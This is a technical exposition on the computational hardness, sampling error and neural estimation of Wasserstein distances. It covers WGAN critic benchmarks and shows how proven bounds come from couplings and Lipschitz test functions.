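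Computing the exact Wasserstein distance is a minimum-cost flow problem on a network with one edge for every pair of points. *Minimum Cost Flows, MDPs, and ℓ1-Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (2021) gives a randomized algorithm that takes time proportional to n², up to logarithmic factors, on a network this dense. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges, even on sparse networks, when the costs and masses are whole numbers of moderate size. Writing down all the pairwise distances takes n² steps, so a method that reads them all can't be much faster. But these theorems describe how running time grows with n, and an algorithm with an excellent growth rate can still be slow at n = 10,000.

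So the exact distance between two samples of moderate size can be computed. This distance is the plug-in estimate, which may be far from the distance between the distributions the samples were drawn from.

A few cases need no linear program at all:

- In one dimension, sorting both samples gives the answer in about n log n steps.
- If one distribution is a single point, there is only one coupling.
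- If ν is a copy of μ shifted by a vector v, then Wp is the length of v for every p. Shifting everything by v costs that much, and no plan can do better because the means are that far apart.
- For two Gaussians with means m₁, m₂ and covariances Σ₁, Σ₂, the distance W2 has the closed form behind FID:

$$W_2^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2-2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{S\,\Sigma_2\,S},$$

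where S is the matrix square root of Σ₁, meaning that S times S is Σ₁, and the root sign also stands for a matrix square root.

### The cut cube

The linear program requires a list of every point, which can be enormous even when the distribution has a short description. If a generator's noise consists of 100 independent coin flips, one sentence describes it completely, but there are 2^100 possible noise vectors, about 1.3 × 10^30. Some linear programs of exponential size can still be solved quickly, so it takes a proof to show that this one is hard.

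The proofs use a class of counting problems called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Each problem in #P is to count the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, such as choosing items that fit in a suitcase. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Such a method would also determine whether each puzzle has any solution, so it would solve every problem in the better-known class NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but very few computer scientists expect that one does.

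Taskesen, Shafieezadeh Abadeh and Kuhn (2023) prove in *Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* that computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard, even between a distribution on two points and the uniform distribution on a cube.

The argument is easiest to see on the unit square. Suppose we move the uniform distribution onto two points, with mass t at the corner (0, 0) and mass 1 − t at the center (0.5, 0.5). If we can choose t freely, the transport cost is lowest when every point of the square goes to the nearer of the two. The points nearer the corner are those with x₁ + x₂ < 1/2, which form a triangle of area 1/8, so the minimum is at t = 1/8. A fast way to compute the distance would therefore also give a fast way to compute the triangle's area, because the cost is convex in t and repeatedly halving the search interval finds the minimum quickly.

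In K dimensions, the triangle becomes the part of the cube where w₁x₁ + … + w_Kx_K ≤ b, for any weights w and limit b. Placing the two points at 0 and 2bw/‖w‖² makes the hyperplane w₁x₁ + … + w_Kx_K = b the boundary between them. Computing the volume of this region is known to be #P-hard, so computing the distance must be too. The standard formula for the volume adds or subtracts a term for each corner of the cube in the region, and there can be almost 2^K such corners. Nobody knows a shortcut when the weights are large, unrelated whole numbers.

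### Coin flips, and how much accuracy is hard

*Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem remains hard without the continuous cube. The first distribution is now K independent fair coin flips, which is the uniform distribution on the corners of the cube, and the second again has two points. Instead of computing a volume, the underlying problem is now to count how many subsets of a collection of items with whole-number weights have a total weight of at most b.

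Take three items with weights 2, 4 and 6 and a limit of 7. Each corner of the cube stands for a subset, with a 1 for every item it includes. The recipe above puts the two points at (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 1.5). The corner (1, 1, 0), with a weight of 6, has squared distances of 2 and 2.5 from them, so it is nearer the first point. The corner (1, 0, 1), with a weight of 8, has squared distances of 2 and 1.5, so it is nearer the second. Five of the eight subsets are within the limit, and the squared W2 has its minimum at t = 5/8:

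| Mass t at the first point | Squared W2 |
|---|---|
| 4/8 | 1.0000 |
| 5/8 | 0.9375 |
| 6/8 | 1.0000 |

With K items there are 2^K subsets to count, but binary search finds the minimum after 2K computations of the distance. A fast method for computing the distance would therefore give a fast way to count the subsets, which is a #P-hard problem.

Approximate answers are enough for the search, as long as the errors never hide which way the curve slopes. In the example an error of up to 1/64 is harmless. In general Taşkesen and colleagues allow an error in the transport cost of

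$$\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{4\cdot 2^K}\times(\text{smallest nonzero gap between a corner's two costs}),$$

and prove that approximation within this tolerance is also #P-hard. For 50 coin flips the divisor is about 4.5 × 10^15. So the theorem concerns people who want some sixteen decimal places, and another one for every three or four coins they add. Nobody monitoring a model wants that.

The same paper has a more favorable result for coarser answers. When the second distribution has two points and the cost is squared distance, the time for an approximation within ε can grow with 1/ε instead of with the number of digits in 1/ε. If we expand the square, the only part of the cost that depends on the plan is which corners go to the first point y₁. The best choice is the share t of corners with the highest values of x · (y₁ − y₂). The algorithm therefore needs the average of this weighted sum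 over its top fraction t, which is a tail average like A_α. It builds up the distribution of the sum one coin at a time on a grid. With 50 coins and weights that are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1, the dominant term in the number of steps is about 300,000, compared with 10^15 corners.

Taşkesen and colleagues also cite fast randomized algorithms that approximate the number of subsets to within any chosen percentage error. So, unless #P problems can be solved quickly, the two hardness theorems rule out a method that is fast, accurate to many digits and correct on every input. They do not rule out fast methods that give rough answers, or exact answers on easier inputs than those in the proofs.

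### What Sinkhorn computes instead

Most people who want a quick answer change the problem. They add a penalty for plans that are far from the one that treats the two variables as independent:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a\otimes b).$$

This is entropic regularization, usually solved with Sinkhorn's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a table whose entries are a_i b_j exp(−d(x_i, y_j)^p/ε) and scales each row so that its total is correct. This changes the column totals, so it then scales the columns, which changes the row totals slightly, and it keeps alternating until both are nearly right. Each pass requires only simple arithmetic, and Taşkesen and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude faster than exact ones. Regularization is also common when one of the distributions is continuous, as Khamlich, Romor and Rozza (2025)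 note in *Efficient Numerical Strategies for Entropy-Regularized Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*.

The answer is different, though. The penalty makes every entry of the table positive, so some mass goes everywhere, including places it has no business going. Take a distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and compare it with itself. The distance is zero. For p = 1 the regularized plan nevertheless sends some mass across, at an average cost of

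$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\varepsilon}},$$

which is 0.27 for ε = 1 and 0.00005 for ε = 0.1. As ε grows, the cost approaches 0.5, the average distance between two independent draws.

The regularized plan is a coupling, so its average cost is an upper bound on Wp^p. For two n-point distributions, the excess is at most ε log n, because the regularized plan has the lowest total of cost and penalty, and the KL term for the lowest-cost plan is at most log n. With 10,000 points and ε = 0.01, the cost is at most 0.092 too high. A smaller ε would reduce this error, but it usually requires many more passes and makes numbers in the calculation more likely to round to zero. Even at ε = 0.01, a crash that moves a reward by 10.8 puts exp(−1080) in the starting table, which standard double precision rounds to zero unless the programmer works with logarithms.

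Two common practices invalidate the upper bound. The first is stopping the algorithm while the row and column totals are still slightly wrong. The table then isn't a coupling of the two distributions, and you have to repair it to get a bound. The second is subtracting half of each distribution's regularized cost against itself, so that identical distributions score zero. This gives the Sinkhorn divergence, which is a reasonable training loss but isn't guaranteed to be above the Wasserstein distance.

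### Samples in many dimensions

Even with unlimited computation, sampling error would remain. If we draw two independent samples of 10,000 points each from the uniform distribution on a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the exact W1 between the samples (the plug-in estimate) will average at least 0.72, although the true distance between the distributions is zero.

This follows from the volume of a 20-dimensional ball, which is only 0.0258 × r^20 for radius r. Balls of radius 0.7 around the 10,000 points of the first sample therefore cover at most about a fifth of the cube. Most points of the second sample have no point of the first within 0.7, and averaging over all radii shows that the mean distance to the nearest one is at least 0.72. Any transport plan must move each point at least as far as its nearest neighbour in the other sample, so the same lower limit applies to the Wasserstein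 distance between the samples. A million points in each sample would lower this limit only to 0.57. In one dimension, two samples of 10,000 points are about 0.004 apart.

A tester who repeats the experiment with fresh samples gets nearly the same wrong number every time, and can easily mistake it for an accurate measurement. Replacing one of the 10,000 points changes the distance from a sample to its own distribution by at most the cube's diagonal divided by 10,000, so the standard deviation of this distance is at most 0.022. Weed and Bach (2017) prove this kind of concentration for Wp in general in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*.

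Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give the general rates. Write μ̂ₙ for a sample of n independent draws from μ, treated as a distribution. If μ has slightly more than a finite second moment, then

$$E\,W_1(\mu,\hat\mu_n)\;\le\;C\times\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}&d=1\\ n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)&d=2\\ n^{-1/d}&d\ge 3.\end{cases}$$

The constant C depends on the dimension and the moments. In one dimension, the exponent is 1/2 rather than 1 because random fluctuations determine the rate.

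| Dimension | Rate for W1 | More samples to halve the error | More samples to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | 1,048,576 times | 10^20 times |

The W2 distance between a sample and its distribution can shrink slowly even in one dimension. If the distribution has half its mass at each of two points, the split in a sample of size n is off by about n^(−1/2), and W2 is proportional to the square root of that, n^(−1/4). Halving the distance then takes 16 times as many samples.

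### Where the exponent comes from

Cut the unit cube into cells with sides of length 2^(−k). There are 2^(dk) of them. The sample puts a slightly wrong share of its mass in each, and for m cells these errors add up to at most about √(m/n). Correcting them means moving that much mass over a distance of roughly 2^(−k), which costs

$$2^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{2^{dk}}{n}}=\frac{2^{(d/2-1)k}}{\sqrt n}.$$

You can build a coupling by making these corrections at every scale, from coarse to fine, and adding up the transport they require. In one dimension, the amount shrinks as the cells get smaller, so the coarsest scale dominates and the total is of order n^(−1/2). From three dimensions up, the amount grows as the cells get smaller, so the finest scale dominates. You can stop once there are about as many cells as samples. The cells then have sides of about n^(−1/d), and the remaining error is of the same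 order. In two dimensions, every scale contributes the same amount, which produces the logarithm.

No coupling can improve on this for a uniform distribution. If you throw n points at random into n cells, about 37% of the cells stay empty, and most of the mass in an empty cell has to travel a distance comparable to the cell's width. Placing the points by hand wouldn't improve the exponent either, because the lower bound of Weed and Bach applies to *any* distribution on n points: the space near n points is too small to hold the mass.

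Rewards and losses are single numbers, so they avoid the curse of dimension, but heavy tails can make them just as hard to sample. If μ only has a finite moment of order q between 1 and 2, Fournier and Guillin's bound for W1 in one dimension contains a term n^(−(q−1)/q). They also give distributions for which this exponent is essentially right, because the sample often misses the far tail. With q = 1.25 the exponent is −1/5, so a one-dimensional reward with rare, enormous losses is as hard to sample as a five-dimensional cube. A proven lower bound on the reward removes this problem by ruling out such losses.

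### Intrinsic dimension and a fast start

A photograph with a million pixels doesn't vary in a million independent ways. What matters for the rate is how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all the mass. If the number grows like r^(−s) as the diameter r of the balls shrinks, the distribution behaves as if it had s dimensions, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. Weed and Bach define an upper and a lower version of this "Wasserstein dimension". The expected error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/s) for every s above the upper version, and no faster than n^(−1/t) for any t below the lower one. For smooth five-dimensional surfaces and other regular shapes the two agree. (Their upper version is never below 2p, so the result can't show the faster rates possible in very low dimensions.)

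You can sometimes prove that the intrinsic dimension of an image generator's output is low. Suppose the network is L-Lipschitz and its noise vector has five components. The network maps any coupling of a noise sample with the full noise distribution to a coupling of the corresponding pictures, and it stretches each distance by at most a factor of L. The error in the pictures is therefore at most L times the error in the noise, a bound that does not involve the number of pixels. Nobody can prove that real photographs have low intrinsic dimension. An estimate of it may well be right, but a bound that relies on the estimate is no more certain than the estimate itself.

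The error can also fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose the data form 10 tight clusters, each 0.01 across, in a space of diameter 1. Correcting the shares of the clusters adds at most ½√(10/n) to the error on average, and moving mass within the clusters adds at most 0.01. The total is at most 0.06 at n = 1,000 and at most 0.015 at n = 100,000, in any number of dimensions. The dimension inside the clusters begins to matter only when the error falls below the width of a cluster. Weed and Bach prove that such multi-scale behaviour can produce very different rates for the same distribution as n grows.

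Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, write that in practice the slow rate often appears only once the error is smaller than many applications require. They take advantage of this with a bound computed from the observed data. On a 50-dimensional dataset, their bound is 0.5 in W2, while a bound valid for all distributions exceeds 11.

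These rates affect any method that uses a Wasserstein ball around a sample, because the ball must be large enough to contain the true distribution. For example, *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) trains a model against the worst distribution in a ball around simulated data, and cites Fournier and Guillin for the guarantee that a suitable radius exists. For a bounded distribution in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the probability that W1 between the sample and the true distribution exceeds a radius x ≤ 1 is at most C exp(−c n x^d). At d = 20 and x = 0.1, x^d is 10^(−20), so the bound is useless until n is around 10^20, depending on c. Figueiredo and colleagues add that the constants in such results are often hard to compute, and the radius can't be calculated without them.

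### Slicing and smoothing

Another response is to replace the exact distance with an easier one. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting, and averages the result over random directions. It takes little compute, and for distributions with light enough tails its sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension.

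Projecting onto a line never increases the distance between two points, so the sliced distance is a lower bound on the full one, and evidence that the slices differ is evidence that the distributions differ. But a small sliced distance does not guarantee a small full distance. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other in 20 dimensions, the sliced W1 is only 18% of the true distance, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift. You could correct for that if you knew the change was a shift. But the two samples of 10,000 points from the cube, treated as distributions, are about 0.005 apart in the average slice and at least 0.72 apart in W1. The distance to the nearest point of the first sample is a 1-Lipschitz function whose average is zero on the first sample and at least 0.72 on the second. So L times the sliced distance does not bound how much the average of an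 L-Lipschitz function can change.

Smoothing gives up less. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate to both distributions, and compute W1 between the results, W1^σ. For light-tailed distributions the sampling error again falls like n^(−1/2), although the constant in front can grow exponentially with the dimension. Adding the same noise to both ends of every move leaves its length unchanged, so smoothing can't increase the distance. And the noise moves each point by at most σ√d on average. The triangle inequality then gives

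$$W_1^{\sigma}(\mu,\nu)\;\le\;W_1(\mu,\nu)\;\le\;W_1^{\sigma}(\mu,\nu)+2\sigma\sqrt d.$$

An upper bound on the smoothed distance therefore still gives an upper bound on W1 once a correction term is added. For σ = 0.1 in 20 dimensions, this term is 0.89, which is larger than the sampling error that smoothing was supposed to avoid. Less noise makes the term smaller but increases the constant in the sampling error. Smoothing is suitable when the only functions of interest barely change under noise of size σ, since the smoothed distance is then the relevant one.

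### Bounds without the exact value

These theorems still allow a useful bound on W1, because a bound doesn't require the best plan or an accurate estimate of either distribution. Suppose an engineer proves that compressing a model's 20-dimensional inputs never moves an input by more than 0.1. Pairing each input with its own compressed version then proves that W1 between the original and compressed inputs is at most 0.1, just as pairing the two robot controllers trip by trip gave a bound of 0.216. Someone who ignores the pairing and compares 10,000 original inputs with 10,000 *other* inputs after compression gets a plug-in estimate that averages at least 0.62 if the inputs are uniform on the cube. The worst-case rate applies to this second approach, and more computing power won't solve that problem, but the engineer avoids it by using the known relationship between the two distributions.

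## Experiments that test estimates against a known distance

Unlike the engineer who compressed a model's inputs, someone who trains an image generator usually has no pairing, because nothing determines which generated face belongs with which photograph. Instead, they usually train a neural network to estimate W1 from samples. Several groups have tested such estimates on pairs of distributions whose distance they knew in advance, and the estimates were poor.

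### How a critic estimates W1

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into images, and the other network scores images in a way that separates generated ones from real ones. In the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, the scoring network is the critic, and it takes the place of the test function in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual. Training adjusts the critic f to make this gap as large as possible:

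$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(y_i),$$

where the x's are real images and the y's are generated ones. The gap is the critic estimate of W1. The generator then changes its images to shrink the gap, and the two networks take turns.

The dual allows only 1-Lipschitz functions, so training must limit the critic's slope. If the limit is K instead of 1, the largest gap is K times W1.

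Arjovsky and colleagues limited the slope by weight clipping, which forces every weight of the critic back into a fixed range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, after each update. This guarantees that K is finite, but its value is unknown. In a stack of ten layers, weights of at most 0.01 allow a slope of up to 0.64^10, or about 0.01, with 64 neurons per layer, and up to 5.12^10, or about 12 million, with 512. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and performed well. They claimed to recover W1 only up to an unknown factor, and only if some setting of the weights gives the best test function.

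Most later work uses a gradient penalty instead. Training maximizes the gap minus

$$\lambda\,E\left[(\|\nabla f(z)\|-1)^2\right],$$

where ‖∇f(z)‖ is the slope of the critic at z, a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. The usual value of λ is 10. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, explain why the target is 1. Under mild conditions, the best test function has a slope of exactly 1 along every route of the cheapest transport plan. Nobody knows those routes in advance, so the penalty uses lines between random pairs.

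A penalty discourages steep slopes but does not forbid them. Take two distributions that are single points a distance W apart. A critic with slope s between them gets sW − λ(s − 1)², which is highest at s = 1 + W/(2λ). So even perfect training gives a gap of

$$W+\frac{W^2}{2\lambda}.$$

With λ = 10, the estimate is 0.1005 for a true distance of 0.1 and 120 for a true distance of 40. Multiplying every pixel value by 400 would therefore turn a nearly exact estimate into one that is three times the true distance.

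A critic with the wrong shape can also give an estimate that is too low. For the robots P and Q, a critic with slope 1 for rewards above −1 and slope 0 below gives a gap of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 instead of 0.108. Training can easily produce such a critic, since 53% of batches of 64 trips under Q contain no crash. Excess slope raises the estimate and a poor shape lowers it, and you can't tell from the final number how much of either there was.

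### Two fixed sets of photographs

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, took two sets of 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. With pixel-by-pixel distance as the ground metric, the linear program gives an exact W1 of 41.21 between the two sets. They then trained a gradient-penalty critic on these sets for 300,000 updates, in batches of 64. This is much easier than the critic's task in a real WGAN, where it typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes.

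To correct for excess slope, they divided the gap by the steepest slope they found at sampled points. The result was about a tenth of 41.21. They varied λ, the batch size, the learning rate and the architecture, and the estimate stayed far too low. The critic may be steeper somewhere between the sampled points, in which case the proper correction would lower the estimate further. (With a *proven* limit on the slope, the same division can give a valid lower bound.)

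The tenfold gap may overstate how far critics underestimate the distance, for two reasons. First, the estimate is divided by the critic's steepest slope, so one steep spot anywhere shrinks the whole estimate. Second, both sets of pictures came from the same collection. If they were random draws, the distance between the underlying distributions is zero, and all of the 41.21 is sampling error. A critic could reach 41.21 only by memorizing which pictures belong to which set. A critic that failed to memorize them would do badly on this test, even though its estimate would be closer to the distance between the underlying distributions.

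Their experiment in two dimensions is less open to this objection. The target was a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, and the reference was the exact distance between samples of 1,000 points, which is fairly accurate in so few dimensions. By the end of training, the reference distance was 6.92 times the normalized critic estimate. The curse of dimension can't explain this gap, though some of it may be error in the reference, because even two samples of 1,000 points from the same mixture are a nonzero distance apart.

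### Better estimates, worse faces

In 2019 Anton Mallasto and colleagues tried a critic that needs no limit on its slope. It uses the dual with a haulage firm's charges, where the charges for collection and delivery may never add up to more than the distance. A network f sets the collection charges, and the delivery charge at y is then the highest one allowed:

$$f^c(y)=\min_x\,\bigl(d(x,y)-f(x)\bigr).$$

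This is called the c-transform. In practice, the minimum runs over the images in the current batch.

Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the experiment at higher resolution on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. At each step they compared the training loss with the exact distance between the batch of real faces and the batch of generated ones. The loss matched the exact distance very closely with the c-transform but not with the gradient penalty. However, the generator trained with the c-transform produced blurred faces, while the one trained with the gradient penalty produced realistic ones. The gradient-penalty loss also did not fall as the faces improved, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that the loss tracked image quality closely with weight clipping.

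The c-transform accurately estimates the distance between two batches, but that distance is itself only a plug-in estimate of the distance between the underlying distributions. To measure the error of the plug-in estimate, Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples from a single 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. They chose this dimension because other researchers had estimated the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and CelebA at about 20. Even with 10,000 points per sample, the estimated distance was far from zero. Extending the trend, they calculated that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points, and an error of 0.01 more than 10^40. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they agree with the n^(−1/d) rate.

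The error is large and differs between generators, so it can change which one appears better. A typical draw from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian lies about √20 ≈ 4.5 from the center, while two independent draws are about √40 ≈ 6.3 apart. Pairing generated points with nearby real ones reduces the average distance below 6.3, but in a small batch it may not get as low as 4.5. A broken generator that always returns the center can then be closer to a batch of real data than a perfect generator is. In the experiments, this happened above about 15 dimensions.

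With CelebA faces too, random batches of real faces were further from each other, on average, than from two kinds of artificial batch. One repeated the average face and was at an average distance of 47.91 from the real batches. The other consisted of cluster centers, each a blurred average of similar faces, and was at 39.44. Stanczuk and colleagues also prove that, among all distributions on k points, the one with the smallest W1 distance to a dataset places its points at the centers of k clusters, chosen to minimize the total distance from each data point to its nearest center. So it is not surprising that a generator trained on an accurate batch distance produced faces that looked like cluster centers.

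The true W1 distance between a perfect generator and its data is zero, and no blurred average can have a lower one, so this part of the problem comes from small batches, not from W1. Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the ground metric also contributes, because two photographs of the same person in different light are far apart in pixel distance. As evidence, they trained a generator directly on the Sinkhorn divergence between batches, without a critic. The faces were still blurred at every regularization strength they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Sampling error is a poor explanation for the blur at a strength of 100, because the divergence between two Gaussian samples of 500 points was already near zero at that strength. But such heavy regularization makes the divergence close to an MMD, so those faces are better evidence against pixel distance than against W1.

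### Pairs built around a known answer

Korotin and colleagues found a way to build continuous distributions in thousands of dimensions with a known W1. They begin with the test function:

$$u(x)=\min_n\left(\|x-a_n\|+b_n\right).$$

The graph of u is a set of funnels with a slope of 1 almost everywhere. Each point x is drawn from a starting distribution and moved straight down towards the bottom of its funnel, and the moved points form the second distribution. Because the slope is 1, u drops by exactly the distance the point moves. The average drop in u is a lower bound on W1 and the average distance moved is an upper bound, so both equal W1. Anyone who knows which starting point each moved point came from can estimate this average from a moderate sample in any number of dimensions. The methods under test received points from both distributions without this pairing.

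The experiments used pairs of distributions in 2 to 128 dimensions, and image pairs that start from artificial CIFAR-10 and CelebA pictures, with 3,072 and 12,288 numbers per picture. They tested ten neural methods, nine of them on images, and the plug-in estimate from 4,096 points from each distribution. Spectral normalization, one of the ten, limits the network's slope by dividing each layer's weights by an estimate of the most that layer can stretch a vector. The transport-map method trains one network to move the points and another to score where they land.

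| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 funnel | CIFAR-10, 16 funnels | CelebA, 1 funnel | CelebA, 16 funnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True W1 | 29.66 | 18.82 | 58.24 | 29.78 |
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | far above 100 | far above 100 | far above 100 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.25 | 36.16 | 212.07 | 64.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20.44 | 13.26 | 178.77 | 78.77 |
| Batch c-transform | 15.90 | 4.21 | 15.17 | 2.60 |
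| Transport map | 24.29 | 23.46 | 37.92 | 41.24 |
| Plug-in estimate | 31.16 | 25.34 | 66.03 | 53.54 |

No fixed correction would repair these estimates, because the errors go in both directions. Spectral normalization gives an estimate about 30% too low on CIFAR-10 and about three times too high on CelebA. The transport map's estimate is too low with one funnel and too high with 16. On the pairs in up to 128 dimensions, the neural methods also gave some estimates that were too low and others that were too high, usually by a wide margin.

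The gradient-penalty errors are the easiest to explain. The formula W + W²/(2λ) gives 74, 37, 228 and 74 for the four pairs, and the trained critics gave 66, 36, 212 and 64, so most of the error probably comes from the penalty itself and would remain with better training. The CelebA result shows that spectral normalization doesn't guarantee a 1-Lipschitz network. A 1-Lipschitz function can't have a gap above W1, so, sampling error aside, a gap of 178.77 against a true distance of 58.24 means that the network's Lipschitz constant was at least 3.

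The plug-in estimate was 5% too high on the easiest pair, its best result, and 80% too high on the hardest. Korotin and colleagues found it precise in low dimensions but "intolerably" high in larger ones. They suspect the images were easier than some of the 128-dimensional pairs because images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

### What a rough direction is good for

WGANs still produced good images despite this. The best defense of critic networks is that training never uses the value of the estimate. Each generator update depends only on the critic's slope at the generated images, which gives the direction to move each image.

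Korotin and colleagues compared each critic's gradient with the true one by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the gradient penalty, the cosine was between 0.92 and 0.96 on all four image pairs, including the one where the estimate was 3.6 times too high. If we could move the images freely, a small step in a direction with a cosine of 0.92 would reduce W1 at 92% of the best possible rate, which is plenty for training.

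The defense has limits, because the gradient directions were sometimes poor too. Weight clipping had cosines between 0.25 and 0.48 on the images, and the gradient penalty's cosine fell to 0.56 on the 128-dimensional pair with 256 funnels. In 64 dimensions, the plug-in estimate had cosines of about −0.27, so a small gradient step to reduce the estimate would increase the true distance. An estimate can also be closer in value but worse in direction. On the CelebA pair with one funnel, the plug-in estimate was off by 13% with a cosine of 0.64, while the gradient penalty was off by 264% with a cosine of 0.96.

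In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) prove that their reinforcement-learning update converges in Wasserstein distance under smoothness assumptions, but they train with a form of MMD instead. Their stated reasons are that exact transport between m samples in several dimensions takes on the order of m³ log m steps, and that Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate.

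Ranking models doesn't require the right value either, provided that the errors are similar for every model. On both image datasets, the pair with one funnel has the larger true distance, and the gradient penalty, spectral normalization and the plug-in estimate all rank it as larger. These are easy comparisons, though, since the larger distance exceeds the smaller by 58% in one case and 96% in the other. The transport map still ranked the CelebA pairs in the wrong order. Ranking the average face above real faces is a much worse failure, because nobody would want a generator that produces it. A ranking by estimated W1 is reasonable evidence when the models are similar and the differences are large, and weak evidence otherwise.

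### Generators with a finite list of images

By 2022, it seemed that WGANs did not minimize W1 and that this was a good thing. *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?* (Elnekave and Weiss, 2025) reopened the question by giving the generator a fixed list of M noise vectors. The generator can then produce at most M images, and the linear program gives the exact W1 distance between those images and the N training images.

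The best possible generator is also known in this setting. If M = N, it copies the training images and the distance is zero. If M is smaller, every image it produces must blend at least N/M training images. With 10,000 generated images and 70,000 training faces, each output would blend at least seven faces. Elnekave and Weiss found such blends with an algorithm that alternates between computing the optimal transport plan and moving each generated image to the best position under that plan. The blends were blurred, and their W1 was about 7,690. A successful GAN generating the same number of images produced sharp faces, but their W1 was about 18,200, so the sharpness did not come from minimizing W1 between whole images.

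Elnekave and Weiss then switched to a fully connected critic, which takes in the whole image at once, whereas most image critics are convolutional and combine scores for small patches. On three datasets of 1,000 images (white squares, handwritten digits and faces), the generator with M = 64 reached an exact W1 almost as low as the direct algorithm's, and its images were just as blurred. With M = N, batches of 64 and the usual alternating updates, it copied the training images, although it never had direct access to them. This supports the view that a rough critic can be good enough for *minimizing* W1, even if its value is a poor estimate of the distance.

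For convolutional critics, they prove that if f is the average of a score g over all the patches in an image, then the gap in f between two sets of images equals the gap in g between the two sets of patches. The critic can therefore only estimate a W1 distance between distributions of patches, so an image made of the right patches in the wrong places could pass as real. If the critic instead weights patches by their position, its largest gap is an upper bound on the patch distance at each position.

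To check this on realistic faces, they compared patches at the same position in real and generated images. The average distance was between 0.033 and 0.058 for the GANs, 0.099 for the blurred blends and 0.145 for photographs of animals. But these are sliced distances, because the full patch distance took too much computation, and a small sliced distance does not guarantee a small W1. The theorems also simplify the critics used in practice, and the exact measurements cover only generators with a finite list of images. Still, this is the best explanation so far of how a WGAN can produce good images without minimizing W1 between images. It also means that a critic's architecture partly determines which distance it estimates, so two critics trained on the same data can give different estimates even if both were trained well.

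### From a benchmark to a deployed system

In all of these experiments, the researchers could find the right answer because they had chosen the distributions. They used finite lists of images, two samples from one Gaussian, or points they had moved themselves. Korotin and colleagues say it is unclear whether their funnel pairs resemble the conditions in which people use WGANs, and they report one training run per setting. They also trained each method until the cosine similarity between its gradient and the true gradient stopped improving, which is impossible on a deployed system, where the true gradient is unknown.

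The experiments show that a critic's estimate can settle on a stable value after long training and still be wrong by a factor of three. The data were pixels and synthetic points, not text embeddings, agent logs or sensor readings, so the results don't show how large a particular drift monitor's error is, or even whether its estimate is too high or too low.

A good benchmark score wouldn't show whether an estimate on a new pair is accurate, since the errors changed size and direction from one pair to the next. On the two CelebA pairs, the transport-map method gave estimates of 37.92 and 41.24 when the true distances were 58.24 and 29.78. If a monitor using this method returned 40 on this month's images, the estimate would provide neither an upper bound that could guarantee performance nor a lower bound that could prove a shift.

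## Bounds proved from couplings, test functions and samples

If a monitor returns 40, the true distance could still be 30 or 60. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to settle for proven lower and upper bounds instead of the exact value. Any coupling gives an upper bound, and any function with a proven Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound, even if neither is optimal.

### A bracket in 20 dimensions

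Suppose a model's inputs are uniform on the 20-dimensional unit cube, and a new storage format rounds every coordinate down to a multiple of 0.1. The exact W1 between the original and rounded inputs is the mean distance moved under the best transport plan, which is hard to find. But any plan gives an upper bound, including the one that pairs each input with its own rounded version. Under this plan, each coordinate moves by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the mean squared distance moved is 20 × 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0667. The mean distance is at most the square root of the mean squared distance, so W1 is at most √0.0667 ≈ 0.258.

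For a lower bound, take f(x) = (x₁ + … + x₂₀)/√20, which measures how far a point lies along the cube's main diagonal. A point can't travel further along the diagonal than it travels in total, so f is 1-Lipschitz. Rounding lowers each coordinate by 0.05 on average, and therefore lowers the average of f by 20 × 0.05/√20 = 0.224. So

$$0.224\;\le\;W_1\;\le\;0.258.$$

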